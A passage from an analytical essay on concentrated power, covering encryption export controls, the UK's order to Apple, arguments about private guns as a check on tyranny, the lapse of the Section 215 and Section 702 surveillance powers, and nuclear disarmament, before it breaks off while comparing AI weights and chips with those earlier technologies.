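Many of those sites belonged to American companies with American customers, whose security the rules were never meant to weaken. Vermeer adds a case from 2023, when researchers found that a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries also had an export-grade version. Its effective key length was 32 bits, so the computer in the table could try every key in about four seconds.

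A government that orders a weakness today should expect it to remain in software for years, because software makers normally leave old features in place so that old devices keep working. Officials in the 1990s might reasonably say they couldn't have foreseen software makers keeping the weak options for 15 years.

### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has gone further than any other democracy in trying to compel access to encrypted data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a "technical capability notice", which can require a company to change its service so that authorities can read customers' data. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

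In January 2025 the Home Office sent such a notice to Apple. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* (2025), a tribunal document based on "assumed facts" described obligations that covered iCloud users worldwide. The notice would have let police and intelligence officers read particular people's data under warrants, but didn't authorise bulk collection. Apple responded in February 2025 by no longer offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that puts end-to-end encryption on backups, photos, notes and other stored files. Without it, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* (2026) explains, Apple keeps the keys to those files and can hand over data when the law requires.

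Britain dropped the first notice after months of pressure from the Trump administration, and in July 2026 issued a second that covers only Apple's British customers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* (2026). Apple challenged that notice too. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court, rejected the government's claim that confirming the notice would harm national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the order while the Home Office refused to confirm it in court.

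The details remain secret. A full hearing should follow in the first half of 2027. The tribunal will consider in public whether the power covers interception outside Britain and whether the government may use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

Singh, in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* (2026), reports that officials say such powers help them investigate terrorism and child sexual abuse. But most iCloud users never turned on the optional setting, so Apple could already answer warrants for their data. The order therefore adds access only to the data of people who chose extra protection. Some of them are criminals, who can store their files elsewhere, and the rest are people such as journalists and lawyers with good reasons to want it.

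Secrecy also makes Britain's order to Apple harder to defend. Abelson and colleagues asked governments to publish technical requirements before they legislate, so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. Britain legislated first, and independent experts still can't examine what it asked Apple to build.

### European plans

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts European Union laws, proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to search for child abuse material, including in encrypted services. An app could do this without a government key by checking each picture on the phone against a list of forbidden pictures before encrypting it. This leaves no store of keys to steal, but whoever controls the list decides what the app reports, and a later government could add political material to it.

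The member states argued about compulsory scanning for three years before agreeing in November 2025 to negotiate without it. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In a June 2025 plan for police access to data, the Commission promised a study of technical options on encryption in 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol by 2030, but the plan didn't include a design for exceptional access.

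### Did the feared harms arrive?

In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years police might be able to understand no more than 40% of the calls they wiretapped, and in the worst case none. Abelson and colleagues point out that this did not happen, and that police had far better means of surveillance in 2015 than in 1992. People now carry phones that record where they go, and companies keep records of their contacts and purchases that police can obtain with a warrant.

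The forecast was wrong partly because it was early. Most people didn't use strong encryption on their messages or phones until Apple and Google began making it the default in 2014, so the twenty years after Clipper are a weaker test of the fear than they seem. The fall in abuse reports from Messenger, a loss to investigators, came after 2015.

Free encryption also helped criminals in a way that officials in the 1990s hardly discussed. Ransomware gangs use strong encryption to lock the files of hospitals and companies, and they collected more than $1 billion in 2023. Escrow would not have prevented this, because the gangs write their own software and would leave escrow out of it.

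Encryption also made possible benefits such as online banking, electronic medical records and safe remote work, which Kehl and colleagues credit largely to the end of the controls. These benefits seem much larger than the known harms. Encrypting messages doesn't endanger the neighbours the way keeping a dangerous virus would, and the more people do it, the less there is for thieves and spies to steal. The case for exceptional access would be stronger if police could show how many serious crimes go unsolved because of encryption. They have mostly published counts of locked phones and missing reports, which don't show how many of those investigations succeeded anyway.

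## Do privately held arms restrain governments?

Unlike encryption, guns can endanger their owners' neighbours, so supporters of private gun ownership often argue that guns also protect everyone from a tyrannical government. Opponents argue that ordinary people became much safer once the state took over the use of force.

### From *Federalist 46* to *Heller*

In 1788 some Americans feared that the proposed national government would raise an army and crush the states. Madison replied in *Federalist 46* that armed citizens would far outnumber such an army. He estimated that no country could keep more than one person in a hundred under arms, which would limit the United States to an army of 25,000 to 30,000 men. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, or 17 to 20 for every soldier.

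Madison relied on state governments as well as guns, because the states would appoint the militia's officers and coordinate their plans. He thought that Europeans, whose kings were "afraid to trust the people with arms", might be able to free themselves if they had weapons, and he was certain they would if they also had local governments of their own choosing. Other passages in *The Federalist Papers* are less confident about militias and concede, as the University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias* points out, that only a professional army can defeat another one.

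Madison's ratio has shifted further in favour of armed citizens. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, well under 1% of the population, and surveys suggest that more than 80 million adults own a gun. But the army now has aircraft and armoured vehicles, and gun owners are much less organised than the state militias Madison counted on. The National Guard replaced those militias, and the president can take command of it.

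The Supreme Court took up the argument in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which struck down a handgun ban in Washington, D.C. On 26 June 2008 it ruled by five votes to four that the Second Amendment protects an individual right, not only a right of militia members. *Freedom Unbound!* (Kopel 2008), by a gun-rights advocate, reported the ruling with delight. In a passage that the National Constitution Center reprints, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that tyrants had eliminated militias "simply by taking away the people's arms".

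Scalia's opinion nevertheless rests mainly on self-defence at home. He accepted that legislatures could ban military rifles such as the M-16, and that small arms might be useless against modern bombers and tanks. American law therefore protects the guns most useful for defending a home but allows bans on many that would be most useful in a rebellion.

### Private war and the monopoly on force

The best-known evidence for the opposing view is a long decline in European homicide. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) combines about 390 local estimates from more than 90 publications with modern national statistics. The table gives killings per 100,000 people per year.

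| Period | Western Europe, average | England | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 | 23 | 56 |
| 15th century | 41 | No usable records | 73 |
| 16th century | 19 | 7 | 47 |
| 17th century | 11 | 4–6 | 32 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 1–2 | 9–12 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | 1.3–2 | 5.5–18 |
| 20th century | 1.4 | 0.7–1.2 | 1.3–3.9 |

Several of the Italian figures are based on fewer than five estimates. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* (2024) continues the series to 2023.

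The early homicide rates are unreliable. Oxford's medieval rate of 110 comes from a town of about 6,000 people and only four of the six years the original researcher examined. According to *Hard numbers?* (Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, 2021), he left out the two years with few killings because he assumed their records were incomplete. Eisner's own team has published estimates for Oxford of 60 to 75 (University of Cambridge, *Medieval Murder Maps*) and about 100 (Independent on Saturday, *Medieval England's murder hot spots revealed in new 'killer map'*, 2025). Population estimates can be even less reliable. One study put Hertfordshire's population at no more than 12,000 in the late sixteenth century, but later work suggests about 58,000. Using the later figure cuts the county's early seventeenth-century homicide rate from 17.4 to 3.6.

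Better medicine also exaggerates the decline, because modern surgeons would have saved many medieval victims. If they had saved half, the medieval average would fall from 32 to 16, still 11 times the modern figure. If every medieval population estimate were also as wrong as Hertfordshire's, the average would fall to about 3, only twice the modern figure. That is an extreme assumption, and Eisner notes that early courts never heard about many killings, which makes the medieval figures too low. Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that nobody has proved a long-term decline. A large decline still seems likely, at least in England, the Netherlands and Sweden, but nobody knows its size precisely.

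The state's part in the decline of violence is also uncertain. In the sixteenth century, courts in much of Europe began punishing killings over honour instead of leaving the two families to settle them. Nobles gave up violence more than other people did, which fits Weber's account of princes taking the means of war away from their vassals. For a peasant, a distant king with a monopoly on force may have been less dangerous than several armed lords nearby.

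Eisner found that strong states didn't reliably have fewer murders. Some Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 people and remained very violent, while homicide fell early in England and the Low Countries, where central government had much less coercive power. He thinks the decline fits better with people's trust in the state than with its power to punish them. Homicide also fell steeply in New England between 1630 and 1800, among colonists who commonly owned guns. A state can apparently hold what Weber called a monopoly on the *legitimate* use of force while many citizens keep weapons at home.

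Homicide rates also leave out killings by governments. If Europe, with about 500 million people, had kept its medieval rate of 32 per 100,000 from 1900 to 1987, murderers would have killed roughly 13 million more people than at the modern rate. Rummel attributes some 83 million deaths in that period to the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany alone. Even if he overestimated by a factor of three, these two states, which had a firm monopoly on force, killed more people than the decline in murder saved.

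### Are well-armed countries freer?

If guns deter tyranny, countries with higher gun ownership rates should be freer. Kopel, Moody and Nemerov (2008) compared 59 countries in *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?* The quarter with the highest rates averaged 388 guns per thousand people and a Freedom House score of 1.93, on a scale from 1 (freest) to 7 (least free). The other three quarters had an average score of 2.56.

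The pattern disappears below the top quarter of countries. The quarter with the fewest guns, 24 per thousand people, scored 2.32, better than the two middle quarters. The top quarter also includes Saudi Arabia, Angola and Yemen, and the bottom one includes Japan and the Netherlands. The ownership figures are unreliable too. In Serbia, a household survey implied 750,000 guns, although citizens had legally registered more than a million.

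In *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification* (2012), the political scientist Tom Pepinsky tested the same idea on more than 150 countries, using a five-point scale of freedom from state terror. Countries with twice as many guns per person scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher on average, but the association disappeared when he controlled for democracy and wealth.

That result doesn't settle the question. Matt Glassman, a friend of Pepinsky's who defends some gun rights, objected that guns might help keep a country democratic. If so, comparing democracies only with each other removes the effect Pepinsky was looking for. But comparing all countries attributes to guns the effects of wealth and good government. Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who plans repression may confiscate guns first, and people who expect violence may buy them. Pepinsky accepted all this and said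 only that his results had made him less confident that guns protect against tyranny.

Glassman also had a good answer to jokes about handguns being useless against tanks. He pointed out that the Iranian government, for example, controls the streets largely with poorly trained men carrying clubs and small arms, who might hesitate to beat a man on his own lawn if many householders had guns. But such a government could send better-armed men, and Iran has troops willing to shoot protesters.

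### Gun laws in Nazi Germany

American opponents of gun registration often say that Hitler used it to disarm Germany. Bernard Harcourt, in *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (2004), found this claim mostly wrong. Seitz-Wald's *The Hitler Gun Control Lie* summarises his findings: the democratic Weimar Republic had stricter gun laws than the Nazis. The Nazi law of March 1938 made rifles and shotguns easier for most Germans to buy. That November, regulations forbade Jews to own any weapon.

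The lawyer Stephen Halbrook made the opposing case in *Nazi Firearms Law and the Disarming of the German Jews* (2000) and published a reply to Harcourt in 2006. He emphasises that the Nazis carried out massive searches for weapons in 1933 and seized them from political opponents, whom they called communists. He also argues that the Weimar law of 1928, which liberals had passed to reduce disorder, left the Nazis with records of who owned guns.

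The two accounts are compatible. The regime let its supporters arm themselves and disarmed the people it meant to persecute, so the total number of guns in a country is weak evidence of whether its citizens can resist. Halbrook's point about records is a fair warning about registration, because a later government inherits the lists an earlier one made.

More guns probably would not have stopped the Nazis. Jews made up less than 1% of the German population. In 1943 Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto, with a small number of pistols, grenades and rifles, held out for about four weeks before German troops destroyed the ghetto. There was a better chance to resist in July 1932, when the German chancellor deposed the elected government of Prussia, which commanded the country's largest police force and had allies in a big republican paramilitary organisation. Prussia's government was close to the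 position Madison described, an elected local government with armed supporters, but its leaders decided not to fight.

### Armed and unarmed uprisings

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They credit the difference largely to the number of participants, because far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla band, and soldiers are less likely to obey orders when their relatives are in the crowd. Countries were also much more likely to be democracies five years after a nonviolent success than after a violent one.

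Later researchers have questioned the comparison. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has already failed, so violent campaigns would face tougher opponents. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that many of the "nonviolent" campaigns had included riots in which protesters threw stones and petrol bombs, and that such riots often came before political liberalisation. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

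The study also can't measure deterrence, because if guns prevented a tyranny from starting, there would be no campaign to count. But it does weaken the belief that people without guns are helpless, since unarmed crowds have brought down several dictators.

### The American South after the Civil War

After slavery ended in 1865, Southern states tried to keep guns away from freed people. A Mississippi law of that year forbade them to keep firearms without a county licence. Congress overrode such laws, and in the following years Republican governors enrolled Black men in state militias. White Southerners formed paramilitary groups, the best known of which was the Ku Klux Klan.

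The armed Black militias couldn't protect their communities by themselves. On Easter Sunday 1873, in Colfax, Louisiana, white men with rifles and a small cannon attacked Black men defending the county courthouse. The attackers killed between 60 and 150 of the defenders, many after they had surrendered. The Supreme Court threw out the few federal convictions in 1876 and ruled that the Second Amendment restrained only Congress. That July, in Hamburg, South Carolina, white paramilitaries demanded that a Black militia company hand over its weapons, then murdered several of its members. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity in Alabama, has documented about 2,000 lynchings of Black people from 1865 to 1876.

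Supporters of gun rights reasonably cite the Mississippi law, because disarming freed people was a step towards oppressing them. But the oppressors were mostly private citizens with guns, and they believed they were resisting tyranny. In September 1874 several thousand members of the White League defeated the police and militia of Louisiana's elected government in New Orleans and held the city for three days. They were armed citizens overthrowing a government, much as Madison had imagined, and they did it to end Black people's political rights.

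Federal troops made the most difference. In 1871 President Grant suspended the right to challenge detention in nine South Carolina counties, and soldiers there arrested hundreds of Klansmen, which largely broke the organisation. In 1874 troops restored Louisiana's governor to office. After Washington stopped using the army to protect Southern governments in 1877, white Democrats controlled the whole region. A monopoly on force protected Black Southerners only while those who held it were willing to use it for them, and private guns were a poor substitute once that willingness ended.

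### Libya after 2011

Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years. When Libyans rose against him in February 2011, they looted army depots for weapons, and by October they had killed him. They needed these weapons to overthrow him, but the weapons alone were not enough. His troops were close to retaking Benghazi, the centre of the revolt, when NATO countries began bombing them in March.

Hundreds of armed groups then kept their weapons. The new government was too weak to disarm them, so it put many of them on its payroll, and more men joined the groups. In 2013 militiamen surrounded ministries until parliament passed a law banning officials of the old regime from public office. That October another group briefly kidnapped the prime minister. Civil war broke out in 2014 and continued, with pauses, until a ceasefire in 2020, which left the country divided between rival authorities. Libyan weapons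 also reached Mali, where rebels seized the north in 2012.

This fits Hobbes's argument, since no group in Libya was strong enough to make the others feel safe without their guns. But Libya was also unusual because Gaddafi had left few working institutions that could outlast him. Tunisians removed their dictator in January 2011, a month before the Libyan revolt began, mostly without guns. They held free elections that year, although a later president seized wide powers in 2021.

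### What American guns cost

In 2023, 46,728 people in the United States died from gunshot wounds, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. About 27,300 of them (58%) killed themselves, and 17,927 (38%) were homicide victims. The rest died in accidents, in police shootings or in unexplained circumstances. The total fell to roughly 44,000 in 2024, almost entirely because there were fewer homicides. The 2023 gun homicide rate was about 5.4 per 100,000, nearly four times Eisner's twentieth-century average for all homicides in western Europe.

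Some of these people would have died by other means anyway. Suppose that 15,000 a year would not have, or 1.5 million over a century, and that a tyranny in the United States would kill 5% of the population, or about 17 million people. Private guns would then save lives overall only if they cut the chance of such a tyranny during the century by about nine percentage points. These inputs are invented, and they leave out the harm a tyranny does to people it doesn't kill and the use of guns against criminals, estimated at about 60,000 to 2.5 million uses a year. Still, nine points is a large effect to claim when no effect has shown up in comparisons between countries. People who already think an American tyranny is quite likely will find the claim easier to believe.

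Societies can reduce these deaths without disarming everyone. The research organisation RAND has reviewed thousands of studies of American gun laws and found strong evidence about the effects of only a few. Its firmest conclusions are that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce suicides and shootings among young people, while "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat, increase gun homicides. It also finds that homicides rise when states must issue permits to carry hidden guns to nearly everyone who qualifies. Most owners would keep their guns if any of these laws changed, so whatever deterrent those guns provide would remain.

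After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia's governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, then bought and destroyed about 650,000 guns. Gun deaths had already been falling and fell faster afterwards, but other kinds of violent death fell too, so researchers disagree about how much the buyback contributed. Australia remained a democracy, which shows that a free country can disarm many of its citizens and stay free for at least thirty years.

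### Guns from printers

Gun laws mostly control factories and dealers. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texas law student, published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told him to remove them under the arms export rules that had once covered encryption software.

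Wilson's company sued and argued, as Bernstein had, that computer code is speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let him publish, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan. In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms, and the files for making them, from the arms export list to the ordinary trade rules, as it had done with commercial encryption in 1996. But people in the United States still need a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online, unlike encryption software. The rule has done little to stop the files from spreading, because copies have circulated abroad since 2013.

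Printed guns have improved greatly since the Liberator, which could fire only a few shots before it broke. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and killed hundreds of unarmed protesters, some of the young people who took up arms printed a semi-automatic carbine that a European designer had released the year before. Their use of it is probably the best evidence that printed guns can help people resist a dictatorship. But the fighters mostly used printed guns only until they could capture or buy proper rifles, and the largest gains against the army came from ethnic forces that had been armed for decades.

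As of 2026, American law on homemade guns varies by state. Federal law generally lets people make guns for their own use without a licence, as long as metal detectors can pick them up. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a rule that treats some build-it-yourself kits as firearms, which means sellers must put serial numbers on them and check buyers' backgrounds. The rule doesn't cover people who print the parts at home. New Jersey and a few other states make it a crime to give files for printing guns to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer.

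In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring companies that sell 3D printers to equip them with software that blocks gun parts. This would make the printer a weak chokepoint, because the software has to recognise a gun part from its shape, which a designer can alter, and millions of older printers would have no filter. Every new printer would also check its owner's designs against someone else's list of forbidden objects.

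## Are concentrated powers ever given back?

Private guns seem to be a weak check on a government that has taken too much power, so it matters whether governments give power back for other reasons. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that after an emergency, governments give back only some of the powers they took, a pattern he called the ratchet effect.

### The ratchet

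Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, explains how the ratchet works. In normal times, organised opponents block most proposals for new government powers. In a crisis, frightened people demand government action, and officials turn to plans they already had. The Patriot Act, for example, consisted mostly of provisions the Justice Department had wanted for years. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of its new powers, but it keeps more power than it would have had if it had kept growing at its old rate. Some emergency agencies survive under new names, some laws stay in force, and court rulings made during the emergency become precedents. Above all, the public gets used to a more active government.

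Higgs's evidence is a history of the United States from the 1890s to the 1980s, and most of the government growth it describes came during the two world wars and the Great Depression. The government also used powers left over from one crisis in the next. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy. By contrast, the federal government did little about the severe depression of the 1890s, and Higgs thinks this was because most influential people then believed that it shouldn't. He therefore claims only that a crisis enlarges the government when the public already sees the government as its rescuer.

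Government spending supports Higgs's argument less than one might expect. Federal spending was about 10% of American output in 1940, over 40% in 1944 and about 11% in 1948, so by that measure the war left almost no lasting increase. Sweden also counts against him, because it fought in neither world war and ended up with a larger government than the United States. Higgs can reply that he was writing about coercive power. The review *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past* explains that he thinks the size of government rarely reflects that power. But his claim is hard to test because nobody has a good way to measure coercive power.

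The result also depends on what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose an index of government power stands at 100, rises to 200 during a five-year emergency, and then falls to 120. If it had been growing by 2% a year, it would have reached 110 anyway, so the ratchet was 10 points. If it had been growing by 4%, it would have reached 122, and there was no ratchet. A commenter on a blog post by Caplan (2014) similarly argued that governments return to their old trend. Higgs complained in the same comments that the discussion was "grotesquely disconnected" from what he had claimed.

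It's easier to check what became of a particular power than to measure a whole government.

### The Church Committee

In March 1971 a few antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. The files led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups, which the FBI formally ended that April. In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had also been spying on Americans, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho.

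The committee reported in 1976 that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters, and that three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI had once kept a list of at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. It had also bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

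The U.S. government gave back a good deal of its domestic intelligence power in the 1970s. The attorney general issued rules in 1976 that limited the FBI's investigations of political groups, and the number of open cases fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to fewer than 1,000 in 1976. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government now generally had to show a court probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

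The circumstances were unusually favourable to reform. Richard Nixon had resigned over Watergate in August 1974, J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI for 48 years, was dead, and the Vietnam War had made many Americans distrust officials. The agencies also kept their equipment and staff, and lost only the freedom to use them at home without permission.

That restriction held for about 23 years, until President Bush secretly bypassed the court in 2001. When *The New York Times* exposed his programme in December 2005, Congress responded by legalising much of it, and Section 702 followed in 2008. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) defends this as an update, since Congress had left foreigners abroad outside the 1978 law and many of them were now using American internet companies. That's a fair point about foreigners, but Congress still responded to exposure by restricting surveillance in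 the 1970s and by authorising it thirty years later.

### Section 215 runs out

A *sunset clause* ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress set section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA later used to collect phone records in bulk, to expire on 31 December 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists the eight extensions that followed. One came a day late, so the power lapsed briefly in June 2015.

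The last deadline was 15 March 2020. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate passed a 77-day extension the day after the deadline. Savage (2020) reported in *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* that House members then left Washington without voting on the extension. The Senate approved a longer renewal in May, but President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened to veto it, and the House dropped the bill.

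In one respect this is the most complete return of power in the record, because the sunset clause restored the law as it read on 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. The FBI could again demand business records only from transport companies, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. It also needed specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power.

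But the clause exempted investigations that had begun before the deadline, and an investigation of a group like al-Qaeda can stay open for decades. The FBI also kept its national security letters, which let it demand phone and bank records without asking a judge. The NSA had already suspended its phone records programme, the most controversial use of section 215, a year earlier after getting almost nothing useful from it. The administration had still asked Congress to make the authority permanent.

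### Section 702 lapses, and collection goes on

Congress has given Section 702 a new end date at every renewal, but the renewals haven't always narrowed the law. The 2024 renewal tightened the rules for FBI searches but also let the government compel help from a much wider range of companies, as Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress in January.

In the spring of 2026 Congress passed several short extensions while debating whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans. A three-year compromise without a warrant rule seemed possible. Then Trump chose as acting director of national intelligence Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's opponents. Democrats who had long supported the programme refused to renew it while he remained the choice. On 5 June the Senate blocked an extension by 52 votes to 47, with seven Republicans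 against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected another by 218 to 198 on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day.

The lapse of Section 702 changed almost nothing, because companies still have to hand over messages until the surveillance court's March 2026 approval expires on 17 March 2027. The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

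If Congress does nothing by March, the government would generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A court that approved a hundred applications every day would need more than nine years to cover the roughly 350,000 targets of 2025, so the agencies would have to drop most of their targets or find another way to collect. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

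The lapse also repealed neighbouring sections that had protected Americans abroad by requiring a court order before agencies could target them. Before those sections took effect, the attorney general could approve such targeting alone.

By early December Congress hadn't renewed the law. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director want it to act before the new Democratic majority arrives on 3 January. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees agree, and one of them, Senator Mark Warner, thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The annual defence bill is the obvious choice, but more than two dozen civil liberties groups oppose using it because that would avoid a separate vote on warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) found the question still open as of 18 November. The defence bill is in trouble over the war with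 Iran and its cost of more than $1 trillion, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

The sunset clause mattered because blocking a renewal takes fewer votes than repealing a law. To repeal a permanent law, opponents need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. When a law has an end date, they only need to block its renewal in one chamber, and in the Senate 41 votes out of 100 are usually enough. Nobody could have repealed Section 702 over Trump's objection in June. But it lapsed because of a quarrel about who would run the agencies, and many of those who let it lapse wanted the programme back within months.

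### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling soon after he took office in 1989. Technicians had taken apart six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh by the time he revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors later found no sign that it had hidden any material.

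De Klerk's government had little use for the bombs by then. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the region, and the programme stood in the way of better relations with the West. Many people also suspect that white leaders didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to the Black majority government they expected. The public had no part in the decision because it didn't know the bombs existed. Officials shredded most of the programme's documents, and the country kept about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, most of it recovered from the weapons.

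When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range warheads and thousands of smaller ones. This was the third-largest arsenal in the world, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers could probably have taken control of some of the weapons within a year or two, but Ukraine was poor and needed Western aid. It agreed to send the warheads to Russia for reactor fuel and financial help. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in June 1996.

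Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The Budapest Memorandum had given Ukraine "assurances" but obliged no one to defend it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent to prevent Russian aggression. He may have been right, although trying to seize control of the weapons could have provoked a Russian attack or Western sanctions while the country was very weak.

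Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear warheads reduced the number of nuclear states, but the warheads went to Russia, which later attacked Ukraine. This was a return of power only in a narrow sense, because Russia already had far more warheads. Anyone who now asks a government to disarm in exchange for promises will have to explain why the result would be different.

### The treaty that lost its end date

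The Non-Proliferation Treaty had something like a sunset clause. Under Article X, a majority of members would decide, 25 years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. That gave members without nuclear weapons a way to pressure the five that had them. Some wanted a series of 25-year terms, the second of which would have ended in 2020.

The United States and its allies pressed for an indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and members adopted it without a vote on 11 May 1995. In return, members got a stronger review process, a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and a list of disarmament goals that included a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. South Africa, which had just disarmed, helped broker the deal. China tested a bomb four days after the extension, and France announced in June that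 it would resume its own tests. Countries signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force.

The non-nuclear members did lose leverage, though probably less than critics suppose. Letting the treaty expire would have freed everyone else to build bombs without disarming the five nuclear states, so a government that feared its neighbour's ambitions had good reason not to threaten it. The American and Russian arsenals also kept shrinking for years afterwards, for other reasons. But since 1995 a dissatisfied member could only complain at a review conference or leave by itself, as North Korea did. A deadline in 2020 would at least have made the nuclear states offer something.

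### What the returns had in common

| Power | Did exposure come first? | Was there an end date? | Did the holder still want it? | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, CIA and NSA spying at home | Yes | No | Mostly | Court control, until 2001 |
| Section 215 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it had stopped the phone programme | The pre-2001 rules, except for older investigations |
| Section 702 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing before March 2027 |
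| South Africa's bombs | No | No | No | All the bombs, but not the uranium |
| Ukraine's warheads | Already public | No | Divided, and without the launch codes | All the warheads, to Russia |
| The five treaty arsenals | Already public | Removed in 1995 | Yes | Large cuts, but no duty with a deadline |

Holders gave power back most completely when they had little use for it or couldn't fully use it. The relaxation of American encryption controls partly fits this pattern, since officials still wanted the controls but software firms were losing sales. When holders still wanted the power, someone had to take it away, and exposure usually helped. Exposure wasn't enough by itself, since Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024, after Edward Snowden had exposed it. End dates have a poor record too, as Congress renewed Section 215 and Section 702 at least eleven times in total before each lapsed.

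Courts did less to curb these powers than one might hope. The secret surveillance court had been approving bulk phone collection since 2006. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 didn't authorise it, but didn't order the programme to stop, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The ruling in Moalin's case came five years later. Surveillance under Section 702 continues because of the March 2026 court order.

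Six cases are too few to separate these causes, several of which operated together. If half of all concentrated powers eventually become public, and exposure makes no difference to whether governments return them, there is still a one in eight chance that any three cases would all have been exposed. Four of the six cases come from one country or its intelligence laws, or depend on decisions made in Washington, so they are weak evidence about governments with no free press or elected legislature.

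The record also omits powers that stayed secret. South Africa might not be in it if de Klerk had said nothing in 1993. A government that kept a capability it had promised to destroy would appear only if somebody found out, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

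## Which lessons carry over to AI?

AI resembles uranium during a model's training and encryption software afterwards. Training one of the strongest models takes a data centre that may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Only a few companies can make those chips, so governments have some control over who gets them. Training produces a large file of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights for anyone to download.

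Controls worked fairly well on uranium and badly on encryption, so a good deal depends on which stage a government tries to control.

### AI beside the earlier technologies

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous germs | Encryption software | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Made-to-order DNA, in part | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
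| Ease of copying | A stolen design still leaves the plants to build | Germs multiply but need skilled handling | Perfect copies for almost nothing | Perfect copies of the weights, which still need chips to run |
| Cost of a fixed capability | High after eighty years | Falling | Almost nothing | Falls steeply within a year or two |
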